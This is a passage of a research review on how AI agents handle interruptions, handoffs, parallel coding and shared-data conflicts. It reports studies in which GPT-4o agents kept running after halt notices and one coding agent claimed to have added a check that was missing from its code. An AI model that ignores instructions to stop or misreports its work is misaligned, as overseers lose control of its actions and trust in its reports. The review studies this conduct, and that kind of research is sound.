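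Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested what agents do with corrections they receive. Their InterruptBench benchmark uses 165 tasks on imitation websites, such as a shop, a forum and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as a faulty first request and a later correction, and the researchers reviewed the rewrites. In the "addition" version, the first request leaves out a detail. In the "revision" version, it contains a mistake, and in the "retraction" version, it includes an extra condition that the user later drops. The two messages together specify the same task as the original, so the original success checks still work.

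Each agent first carried out the faulty request without interruption. The harness then replayed that run up to 60% of its length, inserted the correction and let the agent continue. The outcomes that Zou and colleagues report work out as follows for the two strongest models:

| Version | Opus 4.5, no correction | Opus 4.5, corrected | Sonnet 4.5, no correction | Sonnet 4.5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
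| Addition | 13% | 55% | 13% | 44% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | 4% | 41% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% | 26% | 39% |

The agents clearly used the corrections quickly. In the addition version, Opus reached about 50% within ten actions of the interruption and gained only five more points in the next twenty. But the table doesn't show how much the interruption hurt performance. An agent that never receives the correction can't know what the user wants, so its score is very easy to beat. Measuring the harm would require a comparison with an agent that had the complete request from the start.

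Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring this effect. The first request had several faults, and up to three messages corrected them one by one. Opus solved 5% of the tasks with no corrections, and 21%, 36% and 42% with one, two and three. This rise was expected, because each message supplied something the task needed. But even with all three corrections, Opus solved fewer tasks than when a single message corrected everything (42% compared with 52–55%). The complete request was the same in both cases, so getting it in pieces seems to make it harder to follow, although the runs with three corrections also started from a worse request.

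DeepSeek-V3.1's success fell from 35 tasks to 34 with the third correction. Zou and colleagues suggest that later updates can interfere with earlier ones. That may be true, but a difference of one task is weak evidence for it.

Agents sometimes did better with a late correction than with an early one. When the interruption came at 20% of the run, both Claude models solved 47% of the tasks. At 80%, Opus solved 57% and Sonnet 42%. Opus may have been better at reusing its earlier work, but the comparison covers only two models, both from 2025, and Sonnet's drop was eight tasks.

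In a typical failure, the agent didn't update information it had entered earlier. It was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the map recalculate the route. A language model can easily acknowledge a correction, but the old values remain in the environment until the agent changes them.

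### Interrupting a model while it reasons

InterruptBench delivers its corrections between an agent's actions. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) inserted messages in the middle of a model's reasoning. They recorded a model's full reasoning on a problem, cut it off between 10% and 90% of its length, added an interruption and let the model continue. They used maths and programming problems without tools. They tested open models such as Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small because providers of closed models don't let customers edit the reasoning.

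Some interruptions closed the reasoning section, so the model had to answer at once. Models were usually more accurate the longer they had been allowed to think. But when they were interrupted early on a hard problem, they often kept reasoning inside the answer, sometimes in code comments. This made their answers up to ten times longer, so a user who wanted a quick answer would not have got one.

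Wu and colleagues also interrupted models with requests to answer faster. This did little harm on easy problems, but accuracy on hard ones fell by up to 30%, largely because models sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call "panic".

Corrections to the problem caused the largest losses, up to 60% when they came late. In one example, the lowest possible score was 0 in the original problem, and the correction changed it to 1. The model reread the original problem, noticed the contradiction and doubted the correction. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after corrections to such doubts, based on another model's classification of the failures. GPT-OSS rarely showed such doubts.

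The models' doubts may be partly due to where the correction appeared. Text in the middle of a model's reasoning is normally the model's own, although the instructions did warn that updates might appear there. Wu and colleagues added a few sentences in the model's voice, stating that it had received the update and verified that it came from the user. This restored accuracy on the two easier sets of maths problems and reduced the losses on harder maths and programming. Putting the correction in a new user message also worked better than inserting it without explanation, but slightly worse than adding the sentences.

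As with placeholders for pending results, how a scaffold presents new information can matter as much as when it arrives. But the added sentences describe a check that the model never made. A scaffold that used them would have to verify that the message came from the user, or it would present anything that reached the model as verified.

Such doubts could also make AsyncLLM's probes less useful, since an alert about the Lisbon meeting would have helped only if the agent accepted it. The maths problems are simpler than the Lisbon trip in that a model has no bookings to undo after it accepts a correction.

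### Picking up unfinished work

After dealing with an interruption, an agent also has to remember what it was doing. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests voice agents that the user interrupts while they are reporting results. On average, five agents resumed their report in 74% of cases if the user had only asked for a pause, but in 49% if the user had asked a question. Every agent answered the question, and their instructions told them to resume afterwards. Agents that resumed could still leave out information. Gemini resumed in 90% of cases after a pause, but its omission rate was 43%.

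Sometimes a different agent has to resume the work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B start 75 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. They saved the state of the code at up to three points in each run: the first edit, the first test result after it, and the first edit after a failed test. This gave 181 unfinished runs for a second agent to continue.

The second agent always received the same code and the original task. In one condition it received nothing else. In the other three, it also received the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fixed fields such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts. "Events" in the table are the second agent's actions and the tool results it received.

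| Second agent | Code only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Qwen, median events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma, solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Gemma, median events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Devstral, solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |
| Devstral, median events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |

Information about the earlier work saved all three models a lot of effort, since they didn't have to rediscover what the first agent had tried. The full log also helped every model succeed more often, but the gains from summaries and notes were statistically significant only for Devstral.

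The success rates also make taking over look easier than it was. In 61 of the 181 cases, the saved code already passed the official tests, and the second agent only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases with ordinary unfinished work, agents with only the code solved 14–24%, and the best kind of information raised this to 24–28%. (In the other ten, the first agent had broken something that used to work.)

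*ContinuityBench* compares uninterrupted runs with runs that the harness stops partway and then resumes. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on tasks from τ-bench and two other benchmarks. Interruption reduced average success from 41.7% to 28.0%, a much larger loss than in Async-RBench, where the main agent at least kept its own history.

The two studies differ on how much history to pass on. In *ContinuityBench*, a structured summary alone did better than a summary plus the full history in 11 of 18 settings, while KC and Budathoki found the highest success rates with the full log. A fair coin would land heads at least 11 times in 18 about a quarter of the time, so the *ContinuityBench* result is weak evidence against long histories. The tasks also differ, and a log of commands and test results may be more useful to a coding agent than a long transcript is to a customer service agent. *Benchmarking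 Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) covers both kinds of work with 1,039 tasks, and gives separate scores for what the second agent recovers from the earlier work and how it continues.

KC and Budathoki kept the code unchanged between the first agent's work and the second's, so everything in the log was still true when the second agent read it. If a colleague had edited the code in the meantime, the detailed log could have misled the second agent, as the outdated test report did in Async-RBench.

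### Instructions to stop

None of these interruption and handover studies tests whether an agent obeys an instruction to abandon its task. In InterruptBench, the user still wants the task done. The harshest interruption in Wu and colleagues' study requires an immediate answer, and in the handover studies the harness ends the first run without asking the agent to stop.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether agents would stop when a notice told them to halt partway through a routine server check. The samples were small and the models older. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 runs. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared in the output of a command. When it appeared in the conversation, they always acknowledged it but still finished the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs, so the result depends on the model, and current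 models may behave differently. In a separate test with six models, a scaffold that ended the loop as soon as it detected the notice stopped all 120 runs.

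## Does code that passes alone still pass when agents work in parallel?

Two coding agents start from the same program, which keeps prices in a database. Agent A adds a cache of prices the program has already looked up and makes the existing update function delete the cached copy of any price it changes. Agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each patch passes its tests, and git merges the two without a conflict. But if the merged program looks up a price of 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the next lookup still returns 100 because the bulk update didn't delete the cached copy.

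Xia and colleagues use this example to introduce STALE, their benchmark for parallel coding. Both agents did sensible work on the code they had, but A's cache is correct only if every update deletes the cached copy, and B didn't know this. A late report or a user's correction reaches the agent that has to deal with it, but agents working in separate copies of the code may learn nothing about each other's changes before the merge. Changes to shared live data can conflict while the agents are still working.

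### Counting the failures that a merge causes

Xia and colleagues call a failure of this kind interference, and count it as follows:

Δ = |F_merged \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

F_A is the set of tests that fail with A's patch alone, F_B is the set that fail with B's patch alone, and F_merged is the set that fail after the merge. Δ is the number of tests that fail after the merge but did not fail with either patch alone. For example, if test 1 fails with A's patch alone and tests 1 and 5 fail after the merge, Δ is 1.

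The count is meaningful only if the patches and tests are the same in every condition. If the agents wrote new patches for the merged condition, a new failure might come from a worse attempt rather than from the merge. Xia and colleagues therefore merged the same patches they had tested alone.

The researchers first ran each patch alone on only its own task's tests, but ran the merged code on both tasks' tests. If B's patch broke one of A's tests by itself, the failure showed up only after the merge and looked like interference. Some agents had also edited the test files, which could prevent the harness from applying the official tests consistently. When the researchers discarded those edits and ran both sets of tests in every condition, almost all the interference disappeared.

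The corrected rule can also miss real interference. To catch the outdated price, a test has to call the bulk update function, which doesn't exist in A's patch. The test therefore fails with A's patch alone, and the rule, taken literally, excludes it. The same is true of any test for a feature that only one patch adds. The rule works best for merges that break something that worked with either patch alone.

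### One run in 834, and 105 in 108

STALE's two main results seem to contradict each other. For the first, Xia and colleagues collected pull requests (proposed code changes) from Django, a web framework. They kept 417 pairs that edited at least one file in common and whose human-written patches merged without a conflict. Agents then wrote their own patches for the same tasks. Only one of 834 runs showed interference, with a single newly failing test.

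For the second result, they built tasks around 12 real Django helper functions. A script changed a helper by renaming it, adding a required argument or changing its return type. GPT-5.5, working from the old code, wrote a new function that used the helper. For example, the script renamed phone2numeric, which converts the letters in a phone number to digits. GPT-5.5's new function called it by its old name, and the merged code crashed. Interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs, with all 12 helpers.

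Neither rate estimates how often parallel agents break each other's code in everyday work. The developers and reviewers of the Django pull requests may already have made them compatible. The selection also removed pairs with conflicts, which made up about 36% of the candidates in one batch. The formula's blind spot could have hidden some interference, but the human-written patches also passed the official tests after merging, which suggests that the pairs were compatible. In the constructed tasks, the script always made a breaking change to a helper that the agent had to use, so failure was almost certain. Estimating the everyday rate would require records of parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

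The constructed tasks are more useful for testing remedies. When GPT-5.5 received a short message describing the other change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. The message worked in all 36 runs where the helper returned a different type. It worked less often when the helper had a new required argument, because GPT-5.5 sometimes edited the helper itself, which conflicted with the script's edit.

The 89 successes probably overstate how much agents would gain from messages in practice. Xia and colleagues generated each message from the finished change, so it was complete, accurate and available before GPT-5.5 started. An agent working in parallel may have only a plan to share, and its partner may already have written code that depends on the old version.

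### Two agents with a message channel

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents write their own messages. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Each task asks for two features that affect the same part of a program. The researchers checked that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution that passes all the tests, but in 77% of tasks the separate reference solutions conflict.

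Each agent gets one feature to implement, its own copy of the code and up to 100 actions. It can message its partner at any time, and the scaffold adds the message to the partner's next prompt. When both finish, the harness merges their patches and runs both features' tests. If a standard merge fails, the harness tries keeping both sides' lines. If that fails too, it uses a small language model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

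| Model | Solved by one agent | Solved by two agents | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |
| All five | 1,039 (32%) | 558 (17%) | 46% |

Khatua and colleagues give several figures for the success lost when agents work in parallel. Their "around 50%" refers to the leading models, and the top three in the table lost 42–61% of their successes. Their 41% covers all five models and comes from success curves that weight every difficulty level equally. The abstract's average of 30% is harder to reconcile with the counts, which show a fall of 15 percentage points across all five models, or 46% of the single agent's successes.

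Messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the final success rate. With only a standard merge, GPT-5 succeeded on 13.9% of tasks without messages and 20.4% with them. After the harness tried its other merge methods, the rate was 27.9% in both cases. The messages seem to have mostly prevented conflicts that the harness could resolve anyway.

In one task, two agents had to change the same function in Jinja, a library for generating web pages. The function groups items, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option to distinguish upper and lower case, off by default, and the other had to add an option to reverse the order. They exchanged over 3,000 words in ten messages, nearly all about which lines each would edit. The second agent wrongly reported that the case option was on by default. Neither agent noticed the error, and the merged code failed.

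Some agents agreed on the right things but then failed to act on them. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't verify the claim because it couldn't see the agent's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% to agents ignoring what their partner had clearly told them, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication.

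On 46 tasks, success also fell as the number of agents grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this fall may come from the larger workload, since each extra agent presumably adds a feature that has to work.

Comparing one agent with two can't show how much of the loss comes from working at the same time, because each paired agent also knows only half of the task and someone has to merge their work. A better comparison would keep the same split but have the second agent start after the first had finished.

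### Working in turn instead of in parallel

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues made this comparison in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (November 2026). Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 tasks in which two developers each give an agent a request without knowing about the other. In the 85 "contradictory" tasks, the requests need changes to the same code that fail when simply combined, although one solution can satisfy both requests. In the 70 "complementary" tasks, the two changes must fit together, for example because one produces data that the other reads.

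One contradictory task concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, that checks whether a variable name is valid. The first request is to make its rules the same in two versions of Python, and the second is to let it accept names with dots. Claude Opus 4.8 solved this task when one agent had both requests and when the agents took turns, but failed in every parallel arrangement. In one parallel run, the first agent rewrote the function and the second extended the old version. Each patch passed its own tests, but git couldn't merge them.

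The researchers ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 85 of the tasks. They ran three open models (Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash) on all 155, each in both Claude Code and Codex. The table shows how often the final code satisfied both requests. The figure for the open models is the average across the six pairings of model and coding tool.

| Arrangement | Opus, contradictory | Opus, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
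|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Second agent starts from the first one's code | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Parallel, messages at checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Parallel, messages and the other's request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

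In the second and third rows, each agent knew only its own request, but the agents did far better working one after the other than in parallel, so dividing the task is not the main cause of the loss. The second agent can fit its changes to the first agent's finished code, while parallel agents make incompatible decisions that somebody has to reconcile later. For Opus, the improvement on the complementary tasks could still be chance, because there were only 35 of them.

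Taking turns also cost about the same as working in parallel. Mediratta and colleagues measured cost in tokens, weighted by typical prices, relative to one agent with both requests. On contradictory tasks, Opus cost 1.17 times as much in parallel and 1.18 times as much in turn. Adding messages at checkpoints raised this to 1.63, and also giving each agent the other's request raised it to 2.74.

Taking turns makes agents wait, which would be impractical if hundreds of them worked on one codebase. The second agent can also damage the first one's work. When the two agents' tasks contradicted each other, in 23% of handovers the second agent removed at least half of the lines the first had just added. Showing agents the edit history made this more common, because they often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task. Detailed logs helped in KC and Budathoki's handover study,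 but both agents in that study had the same task.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a compromise between parallel work and taking turns. A planner gives agents separate parts of the code to work on at the same time, and merges a change to a shared function before the code that uses it. This works only if the planner correctly identifies which parts each task will affect and the agents stay within those parts. In the price example, the planner would have to identify that the cache affects every function that updates prices.

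### Messages that arrive but go unread

Agents in ParallACT often read messages too late, which made the messages less useful. Mediratta and colleagues found that Opus agents left about a third of messages unread. They read only 21–23% of messages before their first edit, because they mostly checked at the start and end of their turns. ParallACT's agents had to check a shared file or an inbox themselves, whereas CooperBench's scaffold puts messages into the agent's next prompt.

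The messages had better content than those in CooperBench. In 88% of conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents discussed the code that both had to change, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. Some pairs then failed because each agent left the merging to the other, or because they wrote the agreed design with small style differences that caused conflicts.

Agents that knew each other's requests usually agreed that one of them would own the disputed code. Runs with an agreed owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. This gap may overstate the benefit of an owner, since agents may find it easier to agree on easy tasks. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, so the work was no longer parallel.

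Running tests didn't solve the problem either, because an agent's own tests can't reveal a conflict with code it doesn't have. When each parallel agent could run the official tests for its own request, Opus satisfied both requests in 38% of contradictory tasks, compared with 98% for a single agent with both requests and both sets of tests.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The newer models in ParallACT still do worse in parallel than alone, but the results don't show whether the gap has shrunk since CooperBench. When agents worked in parallel without contact, Opus 4.8 lost 74% of its successes on contradictory tasks and 34% on complementary ones. GPT-5 lost 42% in CooperBench, where the agents could exchange messages. Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks for ParallACT that require coordination, so the 74% loss doesn't mean that newer models are worse at coordinating. For the same reason, they warn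 that their rates don't predict how often such problems arise in practice.

*Relic* (2026), which describes a system for organizing teams of agents, provides a fairer comparison because it includes results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of CooperBench's own tasks. A single agent solved 26 tasks, and two agents in CooperBench's official setup solved 13. This 50% drop is about the same as that of the leading models in the original study, even though Opus 4.6 is newer.

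With Relic's arrangement, two agents using the same model solved 28 of the 47 tasks, up from 13. That improvement is large, though the two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance. In this small sample, changing how the agents worked together closed the gap with the single agent, which switching to a newer model had not done.

Results on the full benchmark have also improved. *Relic* reports that its two agents solved 371 of the 469 tasks left after broken ones were excluded, or 79%. It gives 59% as the best published result for two equal agents. GPT-5's 28% was measured on all 652 tasks, so the exclusions may explain part of the rise.

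A team of agents can even outperform a single agent on large projects. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), agents built whole software repositories. In one project, a single agent passed 5 of 20 hidden tests on handling merge conflicts, while a main agent with subagents passed 18. In another, the single agent passed 66% of the tests for the features compared, and the team passed 46%. During that second project, a subagent called another's module with an argument the module didn't accept, and 34 tests failed until a third subagent fixed the module. Agents in STALE can't make such a repair because the harness grades the code right after the merge.

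### Conflicts between agents' pull requests

GitHub data gives some idea of how often agents' changes conflict in real projects. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents from December 2024 to July 2025 and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. An open pull request may just be waiting for review, so this overlap doesn't prove that the agents were working at the same time.

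Three studies replayed merges to see how often git reported a conflict:

| Study | What the researchers merged | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| *AgenticFlict* (2026) | Over 107,000 agent pull requests, each with the branch it was meant for | 27.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | 601 pairs open at the same time, same agent | 19.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | 115 pairs open at the same time, different agents | 41.7% |
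| Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* | 5,936 pairs that edited common source files and that developers had merged | 21.1% |

The first row measures a different kind of conflict from the others, because a pull request can conflict with its branch after anyone's edit, including a person's. In the second and third rows, each pair comes from a different project, so a few very busy projects don't dominate the result. The 19.8% therefore describes a typical project more than a typical pair. If it applied to every pair in a project with ten open pull requests, about 9 of the 45 pairs would conflict.

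The gap between 19.8% for copies of the same agent and 41.7% for agents from different companies may be due to differences between projects, because those that use several agents may not be like the rest. In 60 projects that had both kinds of pair, Subramanian and colleagues found conflicts in 17 same-agent pairs and 26 mixed pairs. If mixing made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so they no longer claim that mixing agents causes more conflicts.

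None of these studies compares agents with people working on the same projects, so they can't show whether agents cause more conflicts than human developers. Human changes conflict too, as 36% of Xia and colleagues' candidate pairs did, but that figure covers only one project, and the changes weren't necessarily made at the same time.

A textual conflict means only that git can't combine two changes automatically. Usually both changes edit the same part of a file, but sometimes one deletes a file that the other edits, or both create a file with the same name. The changes may still be compatible. For example, if two agents each add one of Jinja's two options, git reports a conflict because both edits change the same block of code, but a developer could resolve it by keeping both options.

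Two pull requests can conflict even when the agents edited none of the same files. This was true of 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs that Subramanian and colleagues analysed. It can happen because Git compares both branches with the last version they share, and one branch may contain other people's edits made since then. The researchers could rebuild the agents' own changes from a common starting point in 48 of the 79 cases, and all 48 merged cleanly.

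A clean merge is only weak evidence that the combined code works, because the code may not compile or may behave wrongly. Subramanian and colleagues found that git's check usually took about 0.02 seconds, so a team could easily run it on every pair of open pull requests, but it would miss the outdated price. To catch that, the team would have to test the merged program by looking up a price, changing it with a bulk update and looking it up again.

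## What goes wrong when several processes change the same data?

Suppose a shop's records show 10 chairs in stock, and two agents each handle a sale. Agent A sells 3 chairs and agent B sells 4, so 3 should be left. Each agent reads the stock, subtracts its own sale and writes the result back:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Stock on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 10 | | 10 |
| 2 | | Reads 10 | 10 |
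| 3 | Writes 7 | | 7 |
| 4 | | Writes 6 | 6 |

The record ends at 6, although the shop has only 3 chairs. If A had written last, it would have ended at 7. Either way, one agent's write erases the other's, which is called a lost update. Both agents subtracted correctly and neither got an error message, but the shop may now sell three chairs it doesn't have.

If two agents each read a record and then write to it, the four operations can interleave in six ways. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other starts, and the record ends at 3. Of the other four, two leave the record at 6 and two leave it at 7.

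### Judging a run without a scripted answer

A concurrent run is serially equivalent if it ends in a state that the same agents could have produced by working one at a time, in some order. Database researchers call this property serializability. For the chairs, both orders end at 3, so a run passes if it ends at 3 and fails if it ends at 6 or 7.

An evaluator can apply this rule without working out the right answer beforehand. The harness runs A and then B, restores the original data, and runs B and then A. A concurrent run passes if its final state matches either result.

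The rule also handles tasks with more than one right answer, which τ-bench's scoring can't. If two customers want the last office chair, the rule accepts a sale to either of them and rejects a database in which both have bought it.

The number of possible serial orders grows quickly, from 2 for two agents to 120 for five. Agents also vary from run to run, so the same order can produce slightly different final states, especially if the agents write free text. Evaluators can instead write conditions that the final state should meet after any serial order, such as a stock of 3. This requires some scripting again, but a few conditions are easier to write than a complete final database.

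A test for serial equivalence detects only errors caused by agents running at the same time. If A misreads its order and sells 5 chairs instead of 3, the run can still pass, because A could have made the same mistake working alone. Evaluators therefore also need to know how often the agents succeed when they run one at a time.

### A state that no order could produce

Agents can spoil each other's work even if they never write to the same record. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's programs. A faulty update had left several services running a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair all of them. Agent B had to prepare a "canary" of one service, a copy that later receives a small share of real traffic as a trial. The canary had to run the same version as the original.

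Agent A listed the services and found three to repair. Agent B then read the version of its service, which was still the bad one, and created the canary from it. A then repaired its three services. Both agents reported success, but the canary had the bad version and would have served it to users at the next release.

Running the agents one at a time, in either order, would not produce this result. If A goes first, B copies the repaired version. If B goes first, A finds four bad services, including the canary, and repairs them all. Assigning each agent its own part of the data to change would not have helped, because they already changed different things. The error occurred because each agent had read something that the other then changed.

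Lyu and colleagues conclude that no stronger model would have acted differently, because every step was correct when the agent took it. That seems too strong. The interleaving caused the fault, but A had a chance to catch it. A's final check listed the canary, which A treated as unrelated to the repair. A more careful agent might have looked at the canary's version.

### Why the problem is worse for agents

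Databases prevent lost updates mainly in two ways. With locks, a program reserves the data it reads or changes until it finishes. With validation, a program works without reserving data and keeps its changes private until it finishes. The database then checks whether anything the program read has since changed. If so, it discards the program's changes and makes the program start again. In the chair example, validation would let A write 7, then find that B's reading of 10 is out of date. B would start again from 7 and write 3.

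Both methods suit programs that finish within milliseconds. An agent may take minutes, so a lock can keep other processes waiting that long, and a restart throws away minutes of paid reasoning.

Agents also don't know in advance what data they will need, so they search whole codebases or list every service before deciding what to change. Locks then cover far more data than the agent ends up using, and validation can fail over a change that doesn't matter, such as a new line in a log file the agent once opened.

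Reading more data also makes deadlocks more likely. Suppose A and B both lock the chair record for reading. If both then try to write to it, each waits for the other to release its lock until the database makes one of them start again.

A restart is safe only if the database can discard or undo the unfinished work, but an agent's changes often take effect immediately in the outside world. An agent repairing a live cluster, for example, has to make a change and watch what happens before choosing the next step, so it can't keep the change private. It can reverse some changes, such as by reinstalling the previous version of a program, but it can't undo others, such as sending an email.

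### How often agents collide

In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) looked for these problems in ordinary agent designs. He modelled six small teams of GPT-4o agents on public examples for two agent frameworks, LangGraph and AutoGen, and ran each team 100 times. A detector searched the logs for values that changed after an agent had read them. It found none in five of the teams. In the sixth, where a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, it found them in 90 of the 100 runs. In one run, the planner rewrote the current task after the executor had read it.

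Khan concedes that the contrast largely follows from the definition, since only the sixth design had shared data that could change. An average over the six designs would therefore mean little. The useful result is that a common design produced conflicts in most sessions, though nobody had built it to cause them.

Another of Khan's tests suggests that the team's design matters more than the model. In six of sixteen common designs, one agent can read data while another is changing it. When he ran these six with the agents working at the same time, the anomaly appeared in all 20 runs of each, but it never appeared in the other ten designs. The results were the same for all three models he tried.

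Khan also ran the detector on existing logs of multi-agent systems. His software could parse 600 of the 1,242 logs, and the detector found no anomalies in those 600. But few of them contained shared data that one agent read and another then changed, so the result is not evidence that systems with such data are safe. Lost updates occur in released software, and Khan reproduced one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

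When a value changes after an agent has read it, the agent might still have made the same decision with the new value. Khan tested this by repeating agents' decisions with the old and new values. When an agent set the priority of a support ticket, 150 of 200 decisions changed. In logged sessions where an agent had read a field before anyone had filled it in, the effect depended on the agent's job. A reviewer reached a different decision in all 43 cases, an engineer in 18 of 33, and an editor in none of 100. A count of changed values therefore overstates the harm.

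A single agent's tool calls can also conflict with each other. Khan tested the LangGraph component that runs a batch of calls at the same time. The task had five steps that had to happen in order, from creating a database to sending it live traffic. GPT-4o-mini requested several steps in one reply in all 30 trials, and in 22 of them the steps took effect in the wrong order. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and avoided the problem. The conversation log lists results in the order the model requested them, so a reviewer who reads only the log would miss the error. Khan simulated the tools' delays, so 22 in 30 is not an estimate of how often this happens in real systems.

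### Conflicts that do no harm, and fixes that do

Khan (2026) describes *S-Bus*, a service that stores documents for agents and records what each agent has read. He defines a structural race as two agents reading the same version of a document and both writing changes to it, without the later writer reading it again. S-Bus prevents this by rejecting the later write, so the agent has to read the new version and try again. It also rejects a write if the agent relied on another document that has since changed.

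In 80 runs in which agents planned data systems, 590 of 639 writes were based on an outdated view when these checks were off, and none of 638 were when they were on. The zero is expected because the checks are designed to prevent such writes. The 590 is more informative because it shows that almost every write in this setup would have needed a retry or a second look.

However, in 600 runs where each agent wrote its own document, the combined result was coherent every time, whether the agents had read current or outdated material. When several agents wrote one document together, turning the checks on increased the share of documents with contradictions from 85.6% to 100%. The checks preserved every contribution, whereas without them later writes erased earlier ones, including some that contradicted the later writes. A language model judged the coherence, and Khan hasn't compared its judgements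 with human ones.

Serial equivalence has the same limitation. Agents that take turns can write a document full of contradictions, so a concurrent run that ends with the same document would pass.

### Changes between check and action

An agent working alone can also act on stale information if a website, a user or another program changes the data after the agent checks it. Security researchers call this a "time of check to time of use" problem. The Lisbon agent had this problem when the meeting moved after the agent read the calendar but before it made the booking.

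In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 everyday tasks involving banking, travel, office work and chat, each with at least two tool calls. They found such a gap in 56 of them, where a later call depended on something an earlier call had read still being true.

They then tested three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans with gaps reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
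- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools caught only 14% of the vulnerable plans.
- Merging the check and the action into one tool cut the average gap in the chat tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences in place, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs. The 12% probably counts only the runs that the monitor caught, because 14% of 55 plans is about 8, and 8 of 66 runs is 12%. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs. Merging the tools is the best supported of the three defences, but it shortens the gap only for actions that developers have merged.

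Web pages change more often than most databases. They load late, refresh their prices and log users out. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine custom-built pages and five real websites. In each test, something changed while the agent was deciding what to do. In one task, the agent was allowed to buy a ticket for no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700.

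All ten agents failed every test in which a value changed or a time limit expired. Seven also failed every test in which the layout changed, because they clicked a position on the screen where there was now something else. The other three identified the button itself, so layout changes didn't mislead them.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents. Their program records changes to the page while the model is reasoning and checks the record just before each action. If the page has changed, the program stops the action and alerts the user. The agent failed all 14 cases without the check, even when its instructions warned it to be careful about page changes. With the check, it took no wrong action in ten runs of each case.

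The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and reduced the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13. This makes the risk much smaller, but a page can still change in that time. Stopping a wrong action is also easier than finishing the task. Many pages change for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement, and an agent that stops each time may get little done. A check also can't help a slow agent enter a code before it expires.

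### What each remedy prevents and costs

Lyu and colleagues compared several remedies on ten pairs of tasks. They took five office tasks and five cloud-repair tasks from existing benchmarks and wrote a second task for each that would conflict with it. They also wrote conditions that both serial orders satisfy. Agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash ran each pair ten times with each method:

| Method | Average speed, ten pairs | Time, canary example | Canary correct? |
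|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1.00 | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 seconds | No |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Validation and restart | 0.93 | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| CoAgent (notification and repair) | 1.4 | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly, but the researchers chose the pairs to conflict, so this is not an everyday rate. Locks and validation prevented most of the errors but eliminated almost all the time saved by working in parallel. With locks, the agents averaged 0.81 deadlocks per run. With validation, they averaged 0.95 restarts per run and used 83% more tokens than agents working one at a time.

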